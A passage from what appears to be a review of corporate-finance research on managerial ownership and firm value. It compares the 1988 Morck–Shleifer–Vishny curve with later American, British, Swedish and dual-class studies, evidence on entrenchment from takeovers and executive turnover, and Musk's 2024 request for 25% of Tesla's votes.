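| Up to 5% | +0.20 |
| 5–20% | +0.29 |
| Over 20% | +0.16 |

Q was highest in the 5% to 20% ownership group, but its differences from the two neighbouring groups were not statistically significant. These figures alone are weak evidence of any fall in value. Regressions with other cut-offs suggested a significant decline that began between 15% and 20% ownership and ended by about 25%.

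In the published article, Morck and colleagues explain that they switched from groups to sloping lines because the results were much stronger, which they take as a sign that the lines describe the data better. They may be right, since grouping makes no distinction between boards with 6% and 19%. But a reader of the draft would have placed the peak anywhere from 5% to 20%, and in the article they place it at 5%, using the same firms in the same year. They also admit to little statistical confidence in 5% as the turning point.

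### Other years, other firms and profits

Morck and colleagues then kept the breaks at 5% and 25% but changed other things. The table gives the three slopes for each version, with standard errors in brackets. Every row after the first includes the controls.

| Version | Up to 5% | 5–25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5.74 (2.41) | −1.40 (0.73) | −0.05 (0.46) |
| Main result | 6.17 (2.04) | −1.60 (0.64) | 0.79 (0.41) |
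| Q from 1979 | 5.56 (1.64) | −1.37 (0.53) | 0.70 (0.30) |
| Q from 1981 | 4.43 (1.54) | −1.21 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.46) |
| Growth added | 5.02 (1.92) | −1.46 (0.62) | 0.78 (0.41) |
| Without the 46 firms with negligible stakes | 5.11 (2.39) | −1.49 (0.67) | 0.77 (0.42) |
| Without 23 oil companies | 7.28 (2.09) | −1.73 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.42) |

The first two slopes are significant in every version with controls. The last is borderline in most of them and clearly insignificant for 1981. The results for 1979 and 1981 are closer to repeats of the same test than to independent evidence, because they use the same firms and the same 1980 ownership figures, and a firm's Q does not usually change much in a year.

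The 46 very large firms had low Qs, and their size might have shielded their managers from takeovers. They could therefore have produced the rise in Q up to 5% ownership by themselves, for reasons unrelated to how little stock their directors owned. Without these firms, the slope over that range falls by about a sixth but remains significant.

Growth is a harder problem, since young, fast-growing firms may have both high Qs and large insider stakes. When Morck and colleagues added the growth of each firm's workforce over the 1970s to the regression, all three slopes shrank a little. But they point out that growth may be partly the result of well-motivated managers, in which case holding it constant removes part of the effect they were looking for.

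Managers' own wealth could explain the fall in Q between 5% and 25% board ownership. A manager with limited money can buy 20% of a firm more easily when its shares are cheap, which would put large stakes in low-Q firms even if managers were not entrenched. If money were the constraint, large stakes should also be more common in firms with fewer assets. But among firms whose boards owned at least 5%, the correlation between the stake and the replacement cost of the assets was only −0.02. This counts against the wealth explanation, though only indirectly, because it concerns firm size rather than share price.

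The result is much weaker for profits. Morck and colleagues had profit rates for 315 of the firms, and defined the rate as net cash flow less depreciation, divided by the replacement cost of the firm's assets. Firms whose boards owned 5% had a profit rate 1.6 percentage points higher than firms with negligible board ownership. This difference was statistically significant, and large relative to the average rate of 5.5%. Between 5% and 25% the profit rate fell, but the slope was barely larger than its standard error. Above 25% there was no sign of a rise. So the part of the curve that suggests entrenchment depends on investors' valuations of these firms, and has little support from their current profits.

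A straight line fitted to the profit data is flat, consistent with the null result that Demsetz and Lehn reported in 1985 for large shareholders of all kinds. Morck and colleagues think a straight line probably hid the relation by averaging a rise and a fall. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) note that straight-line regressions on Q in the 1988 study show no significant relation either, so the finding depends on allowing the slope to change as ownership rises.

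### Officers and other directors

Morck and colleagues separated managers' holdings from those of the other directors by identifying each firm's two most senior officers, usually the chairman and the president. These two owned 6.3% of the shares on average, though the median was about 0.5%. The rest of the board, which included a few junior officers with very little stock, owned 4.4% on average.

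| Whose stake | Up to 5% | 5–25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two officers | 3.98 (2.29) | −1.56 (0.76) | 0.78 (0.32) |
| Rest of the board | 4.34 (2.29) | −1.42 (0.78) | 1.69 (1.04) |

The two sets of slopes are similar, though less precise than those for the board as a whole. The incentive effect could reasonably explain the rise up to 5% in both cases. An outside director who objects to the officers' plans risks losing the seat, and one with a substantial investment in the company has more reason to take that risk.

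The fall in Q is harder to explain for share ownership by outside directors, who get few of the comforts that managers can buy with the company's money. Morck and colleagues suggest that an entrenched outside director may back projects that the board likes and investors do not. Alternatively, firms with large inside shareholders, whether officers or not, may share some other feature that affects their Q.

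The draft's results for officers and the rest of the board differed from those in the published article. When Morck and colleagues compared groups of firms, the officers' stake had almost no relation to Q. No group's Q differed by more than about 0.06 from that of firms where the officers owned a negligible amount. The corresponding differences for the rest of the board were 0.16, 0.23 and 0.17. This result fits poorly with a theory about managers, and it suggests that the officers' curve in the published article is sensitive to the method.

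### Founding families

Morck and colleagues also looked for entrenchment that does not come from votes. They focused on founders, who may have picked the directors and may have the loyalty of other shareholders. In 24% of the sample, one of the top two officers was the founder or a member of the founder's family. Morck and colleagues added an indicator for these firms to the regression alongside board ownership and allowed its effect to differ between firms incorporated before 1950 and newer ones.

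When the founding family was in charge, Q was 0.147 lower among older firms but 0.467 higher among newer ones. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a young firm benefits from its founder's entrepreneurial talent, whereas in an old firm the founder, or more likely an heir, reduces profit and nobody can remove them.

The estimate for older firms is just short of statistical significance, and the one for newer firms just reaches it. The newer-firm estimate of 0.467 compares family firms with other new firms, which had rather low Qs. The newer family firms' Qs were only about 0.18 higher than those of older firms with no founding family in charge. In the draft, which had no separate term for newer firms, Morck and colleagues found effects of −0.125 and +0.226, neither of them significant.

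Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The 1988 article cites a study of sudden deaths among chief executives, in which share prices rose only when the executive was a founder. In *Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) report that founding families ran only 10% of the Fortune 500 firms that became targets of hostile takeovers between 1981 and 1985.

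Villalonga and Amit (2006), in *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, separated founders from their heirs directly, instead of using the age of the firm. They followed 508 Fortune 500 firms from 1994 to 2000. Family firms were worth more than others if the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. They were worth less if a descendant was chief executive, even if the founder was still chairman. The loss came entirely from the second generation. There was no significant effect for the third generation, and firms run by the fourth had higher Qs. These results broadly support the 1988 interpretation, but the recovery in the fourth generation does not fit a steady decline under family management.

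In 1980, large managerial stakes were very hard to separate from founding families. According to the draft, the top two officers owned more than 5% in 83 firms, and in 69 of those at least one of the two belonged to the founding family. The same was true in 38 of the 43 firms where they owned more than 20%. Almost no professional manager had built up a fifth of a Fortune 500 company, so the sample cannot show much about how a stake of that size affects such managers. When Morck and colleagues put the founding family and the officers' separate stake into the same regression, the effect of the family in older firms was −0.125, not much larger than its standard error.

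### The authors' own doubts

Morck and colleagues call their interpretation "not entirely satisfactory". They were surprised that value starts to fall at around 5%, because a stake of 5% to 10% is probably too small to win a proxy fight or elect a director unaided. They think that votes are very unlikely to be the whole source of entrenchment, and that large stakes tend to go with other things that keep managers in place, such as founder status, long tenure or a board full of insiders.

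This preserves the idea of entrenchment but changes what the curve means. If a manager is safe because she founded the company, giving another manager the same percentage of the shares will not make him equally safe.

A lower Q also does not prove that the owners as a group are worse off. A founder who sells part of a company may knowingly accept a lower price from outside investors in return for keeping control. The share price leaves out the private benefits that a controlling shareholder enjoys. Holderness describes research on sales of large blocks of shares in which these benefits averaged about 4.3% of the market value of a firm's equity. If that figure is roughly right for these firms, the benefits would offset only a small part of a 0.32 fall in Q.

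The size of the rise up to 5% troubled Morck and colleagues. Firms whose boards owned up to 5% had, on average, $2.2 billion of plant and inventories and $1.4 billion of equity. For a firm with those averages, an extra 0.31 of Q is worth about $680 million, while the 5% stake that supposedly produces it is worth only about $70 million.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny think some of the relation probably runs the other way, from value to ownership. Stakes below 5% often come from pay. A firm that does well gives its managers stock bonuses, and the managers exercise their options, so a high Q leads to a larger stake. An entrepreneur with a profitable idea may receive more of the equity for it. Firms with many patents and brands, which already have high Qs, may need managers with larger stakes to look after assets that outsiders find hard to monitor. Managers who expect good profits may also keep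 their shares, and investors who notice may bid up the price. Any of these could produce the first part of the curve even if owning shares had no important effect on how managers behave.

Morck and colleagues found the gentle rise above 25% more believable, because its size is plausible and a manager with that many shares probably has little more protection to gain. But this range has the least data, with only 52 firms, and the rise disappears when they leave out the controls.

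## Repeating the study in the 1990s: disagreement over where the curve turns

The 1988 study had too few firms with large board stakes to estimate the right-hand side of the curve reliably. Smaller companies tend to have larger insider stakes, so including them could supply the missing data. McConnell and Servaes assembled two such samples, of 1,173 firms in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986, all listed on the New York or American stock exchange. Insiders' stakes ranged from zero to about 90% in both years, with a median of 6% in 1976 and 5% in 1986. The ownership figures came from the *Value Line Investment Survey*, a guide for investors that reports the combined holdings of all officers and directors.

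### One hump in two larger samples

McConnell and Servaes fitted a quadratic. With m for insider ownership as a fraction of the shares, their estimates were

1976: Q = 0.930 + 1.2145m − 1.2304m²

1986: Q = 1.241 + 3.0644m − 4.0740m²

The formula for the peak, −a/(2b), gives

1976: 1.2145 ÷ (2 × 1.2304) = 0.494

1986: 3.0644 ÷ (2 × 4.0740) = 0.376

Value peaks when insiders own 49.4% of the shares in the 1976 data and 37.6% in the 1986 data, compared with 5% in the 1988 study by Morck and colleagues. Between zero ownership and the peak, predicted Q rises by 0.30 in 1976 and by 0.58 in 1986. Over the first five percentage points of ownership, it rises by only 0.06 in 1976 and 0.14 in 1986, whereas Morck and colleagues found a rise of 0.31. Part of that difference comes from using a quadratic, which can't climb steeply at first and then abruptly level off.

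Ownership again accounts for little of the variation in Q. Adjusted R-squared, which includes a small deduction for each variable in the regression, is 2.7% for 1976 and 6.0% for 1986.

McConnell and Servaes found the same curve in several checks. They compared Value Line's figures with company filings for every 1986 firm whose insiders owned more than 45%. Where they couldn't justify Value Line's figure, they used the filing's, and the slopes stayed the same to two decimal places. The curve also appeared when they dropped the highest and lowest 5% of values for both Q and ownership, and when they replaced Q with operating profit as a percentage of assets. The profit result is stronger support than Morck and colleagues had, since their profit figures showed no reliable fall above 5% ownership.

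### Whether value really falls after the peak

A significant squared term shows that the rise in value slows down, but it doesn't establish that value eventually falls. The same article gives only weak evidence of a fall.

For 1976, both the location of the peak and the evidence that there is one depend on the other variables in the regression. When McConnell and Servaes added the share of the company held by institutional investors, the peak moved from 49.4% to 60.9%. When they also added debt, research, advertising and size, it moved to 69.0%, and the squared term was no longer significant. Its p-value was 0.17, meaning that if the true relation were a straight line, which has no peak, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in six. The peak is calculated by dividing by the coefficient on the squared term, so it moves a long way when that coefficient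 is small and uncertain. The 1986 result is firmer, with a peak at 41.8% and a squared term that stays significant.

They also used the 1988 study's method, fitting straight segments with breaks at 5% and 25%. Value rose significantly up to 5% in both years, as it had in the 1988 study. Between 5% and 25%, where Morck and colleagues had found a slope of −1.60, the slopes were +0.40 for 1976 and +1.21 for 1986. Above 25% they were +0.35 and −0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. The segments, which were free to slope either way, therefore showed a rise followed by something close to a plateau. Much of the downward half of the hump comes from fitting a quadratic, which must fall once it has risen and levelled off.

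This fits poorly with Stulz's takeover model, which McConnell and Servaes thought their results broadly supported. The model correctly predicts a peak below 50% ownership, but it also predicts that firm value is lowest at 50%, where the fitted curves are 0.30 (1976) and 0.51 (1986) above their values at zero ownership. McConnell and Servaes instead compared 75% ownership with zero and reported that firms were still worth more at 75%. Their equations give a margin of 0.22 for 1976 but less than 0.01 for 1986. The comparison at 50% is a better test because the model makes a specific prediction there and because it relies less on the far end of the curve. A model that combined takeovers with the incentive effect might fit these results.

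The results for outside shareholders were mixed. Q was higher in firms with more institutional ownership, which fits the idea that professional investors watch managers more closely. But the category seems to have changed between the samples. Average institutional ownership was 4.65% in 1976 and 37.6% in 1986, and Value Line told the researchers that the earlier figure might cover only mutual funds. Large outside shareholders as a group had no significant relation to Q. McConnell and Servaes could not separate those who monitored managers from passive ones, such as a founder's descendants.

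### Differences in data or in firm size

The two studies used different sources of ownership data as well as different samples of firms. Ownership figures can differ widely even when every company reports truthfully. *A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control* gives an example from 1995. The chief executive of Hershey Foods was a trustee of a trust that owned most of the company, but Hershey left the trust's shares out of its total for officers and directors. St. Joe Paper, whose chief executive was also a trustee of its majority owner, included that owner's shares. A researcher who copied both totals would place two similar companies at opposite ends of the range of managerial ownership.

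Stacey Kole tested this explanation in 1995. She took large firms that appeared in three sources: the directory behind the 1988 study, company filings and Value Line. After dropping 39 cases in which the sources disagreed too much, she ran the 1988 regression with each set of figures. In all three, firm value rose with managerial ownership up to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again after that. The results were weakest with Value Line's figures, and the last rise was mostly insignificant. Kole concluded that the disagreement came from the size of the firms, not the source of the data.

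Her test supports the first conclusion better than the second. It rules out one explanation, but the year and the choice of controls remain possible explanations alongside size, the most obvious one. Her firms also had to appear in the directory that Morck and colleagues used, so the two samples probably overlap heavily. McConnell and Servaes had already tested size by rerunning the segmented regression on the larger half of their firms, and the slope between 5% and 25% was still positive in both years. This doesn't refute Kole, because the larger half of a sample of more than a thousand firms contains many companies below the Fortune 500, but it makes a simple division between large and small firms harder to defend.

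Firm size could plausibly affect where the curve turns. One percent of a $5 billion company and half of a $100 million company are both worth $50 million. *A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control* cites an argument by Robert Holthausen and David Larcker about which figure determines a manager's incentives. They argue that if a manager can change the value of any firm by about the same percentage, say 5%, incentives depend on the dollar value of the manager's shares, but if a manager can change it only by a fixed amount, say $1,000, they depend on the percentage owned. In the first case, a small percentage of a very large firm may supply most of the incentive a manager will respond to, and the curve for large firms would level off at a low percentage of ownership. Fabisik and colleagues later found that the overall direction of the relation between ownership and firm value also depends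 on whether the sample includes small firms.

Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), in *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, also repeated the test on large firms, using 223 firms with average assets of about $2.9 billion and ownership data from the same directory. With breaks at 5% and 25%, each of the three slopes had the opposite sign to the one in the 1988 study, but only the last came close to significance. They thought the original segments were more likely "an accidental occurrence" than a lasting feature of the relation. Their own sample is thin, because management owned less than 10% in 195 of the firms, which leaves 28 to determine most of the curve. They also averaged Q over five years, divided by book value instead of replacement cost, and included banks and utilities. The reversal therefore doesn't establish a new curve, but it suggests that the 1988 pattern is not robust.

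### Chief executives in the 1970s, and a sample from 1935

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach counted only the shares of the chief executive and any former chief executives still on the board. Their 1991 article covered 142 companies on the New York Stock Exchange; McConnell and Servaes describe an earlier version with 134 firms and data for five years between 1971 and 1983. Firm value rose up to a stake of 1%, fell between 1% and 5%, rose again between 5% and 20%, and fell beyond 20%. Morck and colleagues had found a single straight rise over the range covered by the first rise and fall.

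Hermalin and Weisbach's narrower measure explains some of the difference between the results. They counted only the chief executive's stake, which is part of the board's, so a firm at 1% on their scale may be at 5% on the scale Morck and colleagues used. The peak at 1% could be roughly the same peak as before. But the main 1988 result has no rise to match the one Hermalin and Weisbach found between 5% and 20%. That rise looks more like the flexible version that Morck and colleagues also fitted, in which value recovered between 15% and 20% and then dropped sharply.

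Voting power can hardly explain the first of these falls, because a chief executive whose stake rises from 1% to 3% is no better able to win a board election or stop a bid. Demsetz and Villalonga similarly found the zigzag in the 1988 curve hard to reconcile with a gradual shift in managers' interests. The opposing effects of incentives and entrenchment can produce one turn, or two if extra votes eventually stop adding protection. A third turn requires the balance to change again, and the usual account offers no obvious reason for that.

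The earliest data suggest a simpler pattern. A 1934 law first required American directors, officers and holders of at least 10% to report their shares, and the government published the holdings for the end of 1935. Holderness, Kroszner and Sheehan (1998), in *Were the Good Old Days That Good?*, compared these records for about 1,500 firms with 1995 data for more than 4,200. According to Demsetz and Villalonga, the study's version of the 1988 test showed value rising significantly with managerial ownership up to 5%, with no significant relation beyond that. This result confirms only the first segment of the 1988 curve, though later writers sometimes cite it as confirmation of the whole curve.

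Average managerial ownership rose from 13% in 1935 to 21% in 1995, and the median doubled from 7% to 14%. Holderness and colleagues attribute much of the increase to lower volatility and better hedging, which make it less risky for managers to keep their wealth in one company. If firm value generally fell as ownership rose from 5% to 25%, the typical firm would have moved further into the harmful range over those sixty years. That seems unlikely, though it is possible if managers gained what other shareholders lost. The increase is stronger evidence against a general rule than against the 1988 finding itself, because the very largest firms had similar ownership percentages in 1935 and 1995.

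### Britain and Sweden

In British studies, the number of turns in the curve depends heavily on the equation used. Helen Short and Kevin Keasey reported a significant cubic relation in 1999, and a cubic can turn twice. In 2004 Davies and colleagues reported a quintic, which has a fifth-power term and can turn four times. Florackis, Kostakis and Ozkan, in *Managerial ownership and performance*, used a semi-parametric method, which lets the data determine the number and position of the turns. They found support for an incentive effect at stakes below 15%, but their results above that level did not support a strong conclusion in either direction.

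Sweden is a better place to test the theory because its companies face different kinds of discipline. Enqvist (2005), in *Managerial Ownership, Controlling Shareholders and Firm Performance*, followed 203 listed non-financial companies from 1985 to 2000. The regressions compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as a famous brand. As the chief executive's stake grew, firm value first fell and then rose, forming a U instead of a hump. Value was lowest when the chief executive held 34.6% of the equity or 49.1% of the votes, two figures that differ because many Swedish companies have shares with unequal votes. At that point, Q was roughly 15% below its level for a chief executive with no shares.

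Hostile takeovers are very rare in Sweden, where a holder of 10% can block a bid, so a growing stake removes little takeover discipline. But a chief executive without many shares often answers to a large shareholder who can dismiss them. In 62% of Enqvist's observations, one shareholder had more than a quarter of the votes. A chief executive who becomes that shareholder no longer faces the main source of discipline, which could explain the fall in firm value even though takeovers are rare.

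Enqvist also separated control from cash-flow rights. Q was lower where the chief executive held more than 25% of the votes and was the largest shareholder, but among these firms it rose with the chief executive's share of the equity. By these estimates, the equity stake would have to reach about 75% before the gain offset the loss, although the gain was only marginally significant. Enqvist separately examined controlling shareholders who did not run the company and found no significant effect on Q. This approach tests the entrenchment argument more directly than a regression on a single ownership percentage can.

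The Swedish U-shaped curve doesn't rule out an early peak. The ownership register listed only each company's 25 largest holders, and Enqvist entered zero for any chief executive outside that group, so one with half a percent could be recorded as owning nothing. A quadratic also has only one turning point, which here was the low point. It therefore could not have shown a short rise over the first few percent, like the one in the American studies.

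### What the turning points have in common

| Study | Firms | Whose shares | Form | Turning points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues | 371 large US, 1980 | Directors with at least 0.2% | Segments | Peak 5%, low 25% |
| McConnell and Servaes | 1,173 US, 1976 | Officers and directors | Quadratic | Peak 49.4%; 69.0% with controls |
| McConnell and Servaes | 1,093 US, 1986 | Officers and directors | Quadratic | Peak 37.6%; 41.8% with controls |
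| Hermalin and Weisbach | 142 US, 1971–83 | Present and former chief executives | Segments | Peak 1%, low 5%, peak 20% |
| Kole | Large US, three data sources | Insiders | Segments, 1988 breaks | Peak 5%, low 25%; last rise weak |
| Holderness and colleagues | About 1,500 US, 1935 | Officers and directors | Segments, 1988 breaks | Rise to 5%, then nothing significant |
| Demsetz and Villalonga | 223 large US, 1976–80 | Managers and directors | Segments, 1988 breaks | Low 5%, peak 25%; mostly insignificant |
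| Florackis and colleagues | British | Managers | Semi-parametric | Rise below 15%, then unclear |
| Enqvist | 203 Swedish, 1985–2000 | Chief executive | Quadratic | Low 34.6% of equity, 49.1% of votes |

The 5% figure appears several times in the table, mostly because later researchers reused the breaks that Morck and colleagues had picked. A regression with a break at 5% can show that the slope differs on either side of it, but not that the change happens there rather than at 3% or 8%. The peaks of the quadratics are estimated from the data, but they moved by as much as 20 percentage points when the controls changed.

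Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and no other officer or director owns any shares, so every definition of managerial ownership gives the same number. The executive then buys another 1% of the company. The 1988 estimates associate this purchase with a fall in Q of about 0.016, while McConnell and Servaes's 1986 curve associates it with a rise of about 0.022. Hermalin and Weisbach's results and the British results also point to a rise, while the Swedish results point to a fall.

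Most of the American studies agree that firms whose insiders own a few percent are worth more than those whose insiders own almost nothing, but they disagree on where that relation stops and whether value falls afterwards. A board could therefore find a published curve to support either capping its managers' holdings at 5% or encouraging them to reach 40%. The answer may well differ between companies, depending on their size, their voting rules and who else owns a large block. If so, a single curve fitted to all of them could peak at a stake that is right for very few.

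## Whether larger stakes protect managers from removal

The curve is at best indirect evidence that large stakes protect managers. More direct evidence comes from what happens after a takeover bid, poor results or a manager's death in office.

### Takeover bids

Weston observed in 1979, as cited by Morck and colleagues, that no firm whose insiders held more than 30% of the shares had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover. The strength of this evidence depends on how many takeovers it covers. In the 1988 sample, boards held more than 30% in 43 of the 371 firms, or 11.6%. If the same proportion applied to potential targets, and ownership did not affect which of them were taken over, the chance that none of 20 hostile takeovers involved a high-ownership firm would be about 8%. For 40 takeovers, it would be less than 1%.

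A takeover also counts as hostile only if the managers oppose it. If a family with 40% of the shares likes the price, it agrees to the deal, which then counts as friendly. Weston's record could therefore mean that insiders with large stakes can defeat any bid they oppose, or that they oppose fewer bids.

In their 1984 article *Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance*, Walkling and Long studied cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers shareholders cash for their shares. Target managers whose personal wealth stood to gain more from the bid were less likely to fight it.

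A larger stake gives a chief executive more votes to resist a takeover, but its cash-flow rights weaken the motive to do so. Suppose a chief executive's job is worth $10 million to them over its remaining years, and a bidder offers $300 million more than the company's market value. A chief executive with 1% of the shares would gain $3 million on them but lose the job, and so is better off fighting the bid. One with 5% would gain $15 million and is better off accepting. The gain on the shares equals the value of the job at a stake of about 3.3%. A chief executive with 20% has far more votes with which to stop the bid, but would give up $60 million by stopping it.

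This example treats the value of the job as fixed, but a manager who diverts money from the company has more to lose. In the earlier worked example, a manager with 25% of the shares and no outside discipline ran a firm worth 62.5 and had private gains of about 23.4, which together with the shares came to about 39. A bidder who would end the diversion could make the firm worth 100, but even at that price the manager's shares would fetch only 25, so the manager would refuse the offer. In that example, a manager with any stake short of full ownership would also refuse, because one who preferred their share of 100 could have had it by diverting nothing.

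A private payment could still allow such a deal to go through, since the firm and the manager's private gains are together worth only 86. Some managers give up control peacefully if the terms are generous enough, and others want to retire. In Stulz's model, managers never sell to the bidder, so the model excludes these possibilities.

Walkling and Long's result therefore doesn't refute the entrenchment argument. It shows that managers weigh a bid by what it does for them, which is a premise of that argument. The result also comes only from actual bids. A bidder who expects a manager with 40% of the shares to refuse will usually not spend money on an offer, so the most secure managers may never appear in a sample of bids.

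### Dismissal after bad results

Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Ownership structure and top executive turnover*, found that companies changed their top executive less often when officers and directors owned more of the company, and more often when an outsider held a large block of shares. The analysis accounted for how well the shares had performed.

Low turnover can have causes other than entrenchment. Founders may stay because they enjoy the work, and managers with a lot of their own money in the company may run it well. But the same article also reports that turnover depended less on the share price where managers owned more, and these causes explain that less easily.

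Suppose that at companies whose managers own almost nothing, 8% of chief executives leave after a good year and 20% after a bad one. If chief executives with large stakes merely liked their jobs more, both figures would be lower for them, perhaps 4% and 10%, and a bad year would still more than double the risk of departure. If they were safe from dismissal, the figures might be 6% and 7%, because most departures would be retirements unrelated to results. Denis and colleagues found something closer to the second pattern.

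A weak link between share price and dismissal at companies with a large inside owner doesn't prove entrenchment. Their directors may know the business well enough to ignore a bad year in the stock market, so this could reflect good judgement. Counting every change of top executive also mixes dismissals with retirements.

In a later British article, *Ownership Structure, Firm Performance and Top Executive Change*, Dahya, Lonie and Power (1998) found that senior executives were less likely to be forced out if they owned more of the company. Poor performance made a forced exit much more likely, but generally only where managers owned less than 1% of the company.

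A stake at this threshold carries far too few votes to protect an executive. An executive with 2% of a listed company may well have founded it, or have been there long enough to choose most of the directors, and either could explain the protection. Company size could also explain it. One percent of a very large company is very expensive, so executives below the threshold will more often run large companies, where professional investors pay closer attention to results.

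The British threshold of 1% is similar to Hermalin and Weisbach's finding that the value of American firms began to fall once the chief executive's stake passed 1%. The countries and samples differ, and both figures may partly reflect how the researchers divided their data. But if protection from dismissal does begin at such a small stake, that would help explain why firm value peaks so early, which seemed puzzling in 1988.

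Ownership and turnover also affect each other. *Ownership and Board Structures in Publicly Traded Corporations* (1998) followed 583 firms from 1983 to 1992 and found that a substantial fraction had a large change in ownership or in the board in any given year. These changes were strongly related to top executives' departures, earlier share-price performance and takeover threats, and companies did not reverse them over the next three years. For example, when a founding chief executive leaves and sells their shares, the company also loses its large insider stake. A researcher who measured ownership after the departure would wrongly conclude that a small stake had made the founder easy to remove.

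### What happens to the share price when a manager dies

Boards usually dismiss managers after bad news, so the share price that day reflects the news as well as the departure. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because their timing is unrelated to the company's results. If the price rises after a manager dies suddenly, investors expect the company to be worth more without that person, which suggests that someone should have replaced them earlier but did not or could not.

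Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, studied 53 unexpected deaths of senior executives. On average, the share price hardly moved between the death and the obituary. But the returns were more spread out than usual, so investors seem to have regretted some of the deaths and welcomed others. The reaction was related to whether the executive had founded the company, to measures of the executive's talent and responsibilities, and to how costly it would have been to renegotiate or end the employment contract. Founders were the group whose deaths raised prices, and Morck and colleagues relied on this result.

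The rise in the share price after the founder's death has two possible explanations. Investors may have thought the founder a poor manager, or they may have expected the heirs to sell the founder's shares, which would open the company to a takeover at a premium. Myron Slovin and Marie Sushka reported in 1993 that the price reaction to the death of a large inside shareholder increased with the size of that person's holding. This suggests that the shares matter as well as the founder's standing, but it cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict a larger rise when a larger block may be sold.

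More recent evidence makes the effect of founders look less uniform. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, also find that many deaths of chief executives cause large price changes, some up and some down. In an earlier draft, the average price fell by 3.25% over three days when a founder died suddenly, relative to what the market's movements would predict. That is the opposite of the 1985 result. It depended heavily on age:

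| Founder who died suddenly | Average price change over three days |
|---|---|
| All founders | −3.25% |
| In the youngest third of chief executives | −8.82% |
| In the oldest third | +5.26% |

A rise of 5% is large for the loss of someone who would probably have retired within a few years, so investors apparently expected those remaining years to be expensive. The split by age resembles the 1988 finding that family management was associated with a higher Q in newer firms and a lower one in older firms. This suggests that protection from dismissal costs shareholders little while a founder is still good at the job and much more later, though the founder's stake may not have changed. A regression on the percentage of shares would not detect this difference.

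### Votes and money apart

In a company with a single class of shares, votes and cash-flow rights rise together, so no regression on such companies can separate their effects.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explain in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* why a company might want to keep votes and claims on profits together. How a company divides votes among its securities determines which of them a bidder has to buy to gain control. If one class has all the votes and a tenth of the profits, someone who wants control for private reasons can buy that class alone, and then bears only a tenth of any damage to profits. Under one share, one vote, the same person must buy a much larger claim on the profits.

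In pyramids and dual-class companies (those with two classes of shares), a shareholder's cash-flow rights and control rights can differ. Two well-known articles used such companies to estimate the incentive and entrenchment effects separately. In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) measured both kinds of rights for the largest shareholder of each of 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies.

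A family that owns 30% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a manufacturer, has a claim on 12% of the manufacturer's profits. Researchers commonly measure the family's control by the smallest stake in the chain, which is 30%. If the family makes the manufacturer overpay by $10 million for supplies from another business that the family owns outright, it gains $10 million through that business and loses only $1.2 million through its stake in the manufacturer.

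Claessens and colleagues found that firm value rose with the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights, as the incentive effect predicts, and fell when control rights exceeded them, as the entrenchment argument predicts. Neither result depends on where a researcher sets breakpoints in ownership. Enqvist found similar results for controlling chief executives in Sweden.

However, the largest shareholder in the East Asian sample can appoint and dismiss managers but need not be one. A family also decides where in its pyramid to place each company. If it prefers to hold a small claim on its weaker businesses and a large one on its best, companies with a gap between control and cash-flow rights would have low values even if the family never diverted any money from them.

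*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) used a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies to study how insiders' cash-flow rights and voting rights relate to company value. With both entered separately in the same regression, value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their voting rights. Because a company's value may influence whether it chooses to have two share classes, they also used instrumental variables, which are factors that help predict whether a company has two classes but should not otherwise affect its value. The evidence they describe as strong comes from the ordinary regressions, which cannot rule out that influence.

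*Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* reports that about 6% of American public companies had two classes of shares, and describes these companies as practically immune to hostile takeover. Among them, those with stronger boards had higher firm values. Shareholder rights were related to value only where boards were weakest. So directors seem to matter where a hostile takeover is unlikely, which supports Fama and Jensen's view that organisations rely on one check when they lack another.

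The same article reports that companies which merged their two share classes into one then adopted more takeover defences, though they also made their boards more independent. Managers who give up votes may therefore replace them with other forms of protection. A study that measured only votes would count such a company as having made its managers easier to remove, and would miss the added defences.

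Adams and Ferreira (2026) review the research in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* and call it inconclusive on whether dual-class shares raise or lower firm value. They suspect that researchers have concentrated too much on entrenchment and too little on founders' visions for their companies. Investors may accept weak votes so that the founder can pursue a plan that most shareholders would abandon after two bad years. In that case, they are paying partly for the founder's protection from removal. Share prices after founders' deaths suggest that this protection can be worth the price when the founder is young but not when the founder is old. The shares usually keep their extra votes as the founder ages.

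### Elon Musk and a quarter of Tesla's votes

In January 2024, Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, took the rare step of publicly asking for protection from his own shareholders. He owned about 13% of the company and wrote that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in artificial intelligence and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. The Sherbrooke Record's *Musk wants more voting control at Tesla before expanding automaker's AI work* reports his view that, if he had 25%, other shareholders could still override him if twice as many voted against him as for him. He thought that 15% or lower would make a takeover by "dubious interests" too easy.

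The calculation is the one a bidder makes in Stulz's model. If every share votes and Musk has a fraction v of the votes, his opponents need half of the total, and his supporters among the other shareholders have at most 0.5 − v. The ratio at which the others can defeat him is therefore

0.5 ÷ (0.5 − v)

| Musk's votes | Share of the other votes needed to defeat him | Votes against him for each vote in favour |
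|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 1.35 |
| 15% | 59% | 1.43 |
| 19.9% | 62% | 1.66 |
| 25% | 67% | 2.00 |
| 29% | 70% | 2.38 |

In this table, a manager's protection grows smoothly with his stake, with no jump at 15% or 25%. The table assumes that every share is voted. If only three quarters of the other shares were voted, a stake of 19.9% would be enough to force his opponents to win those votes by two to one.

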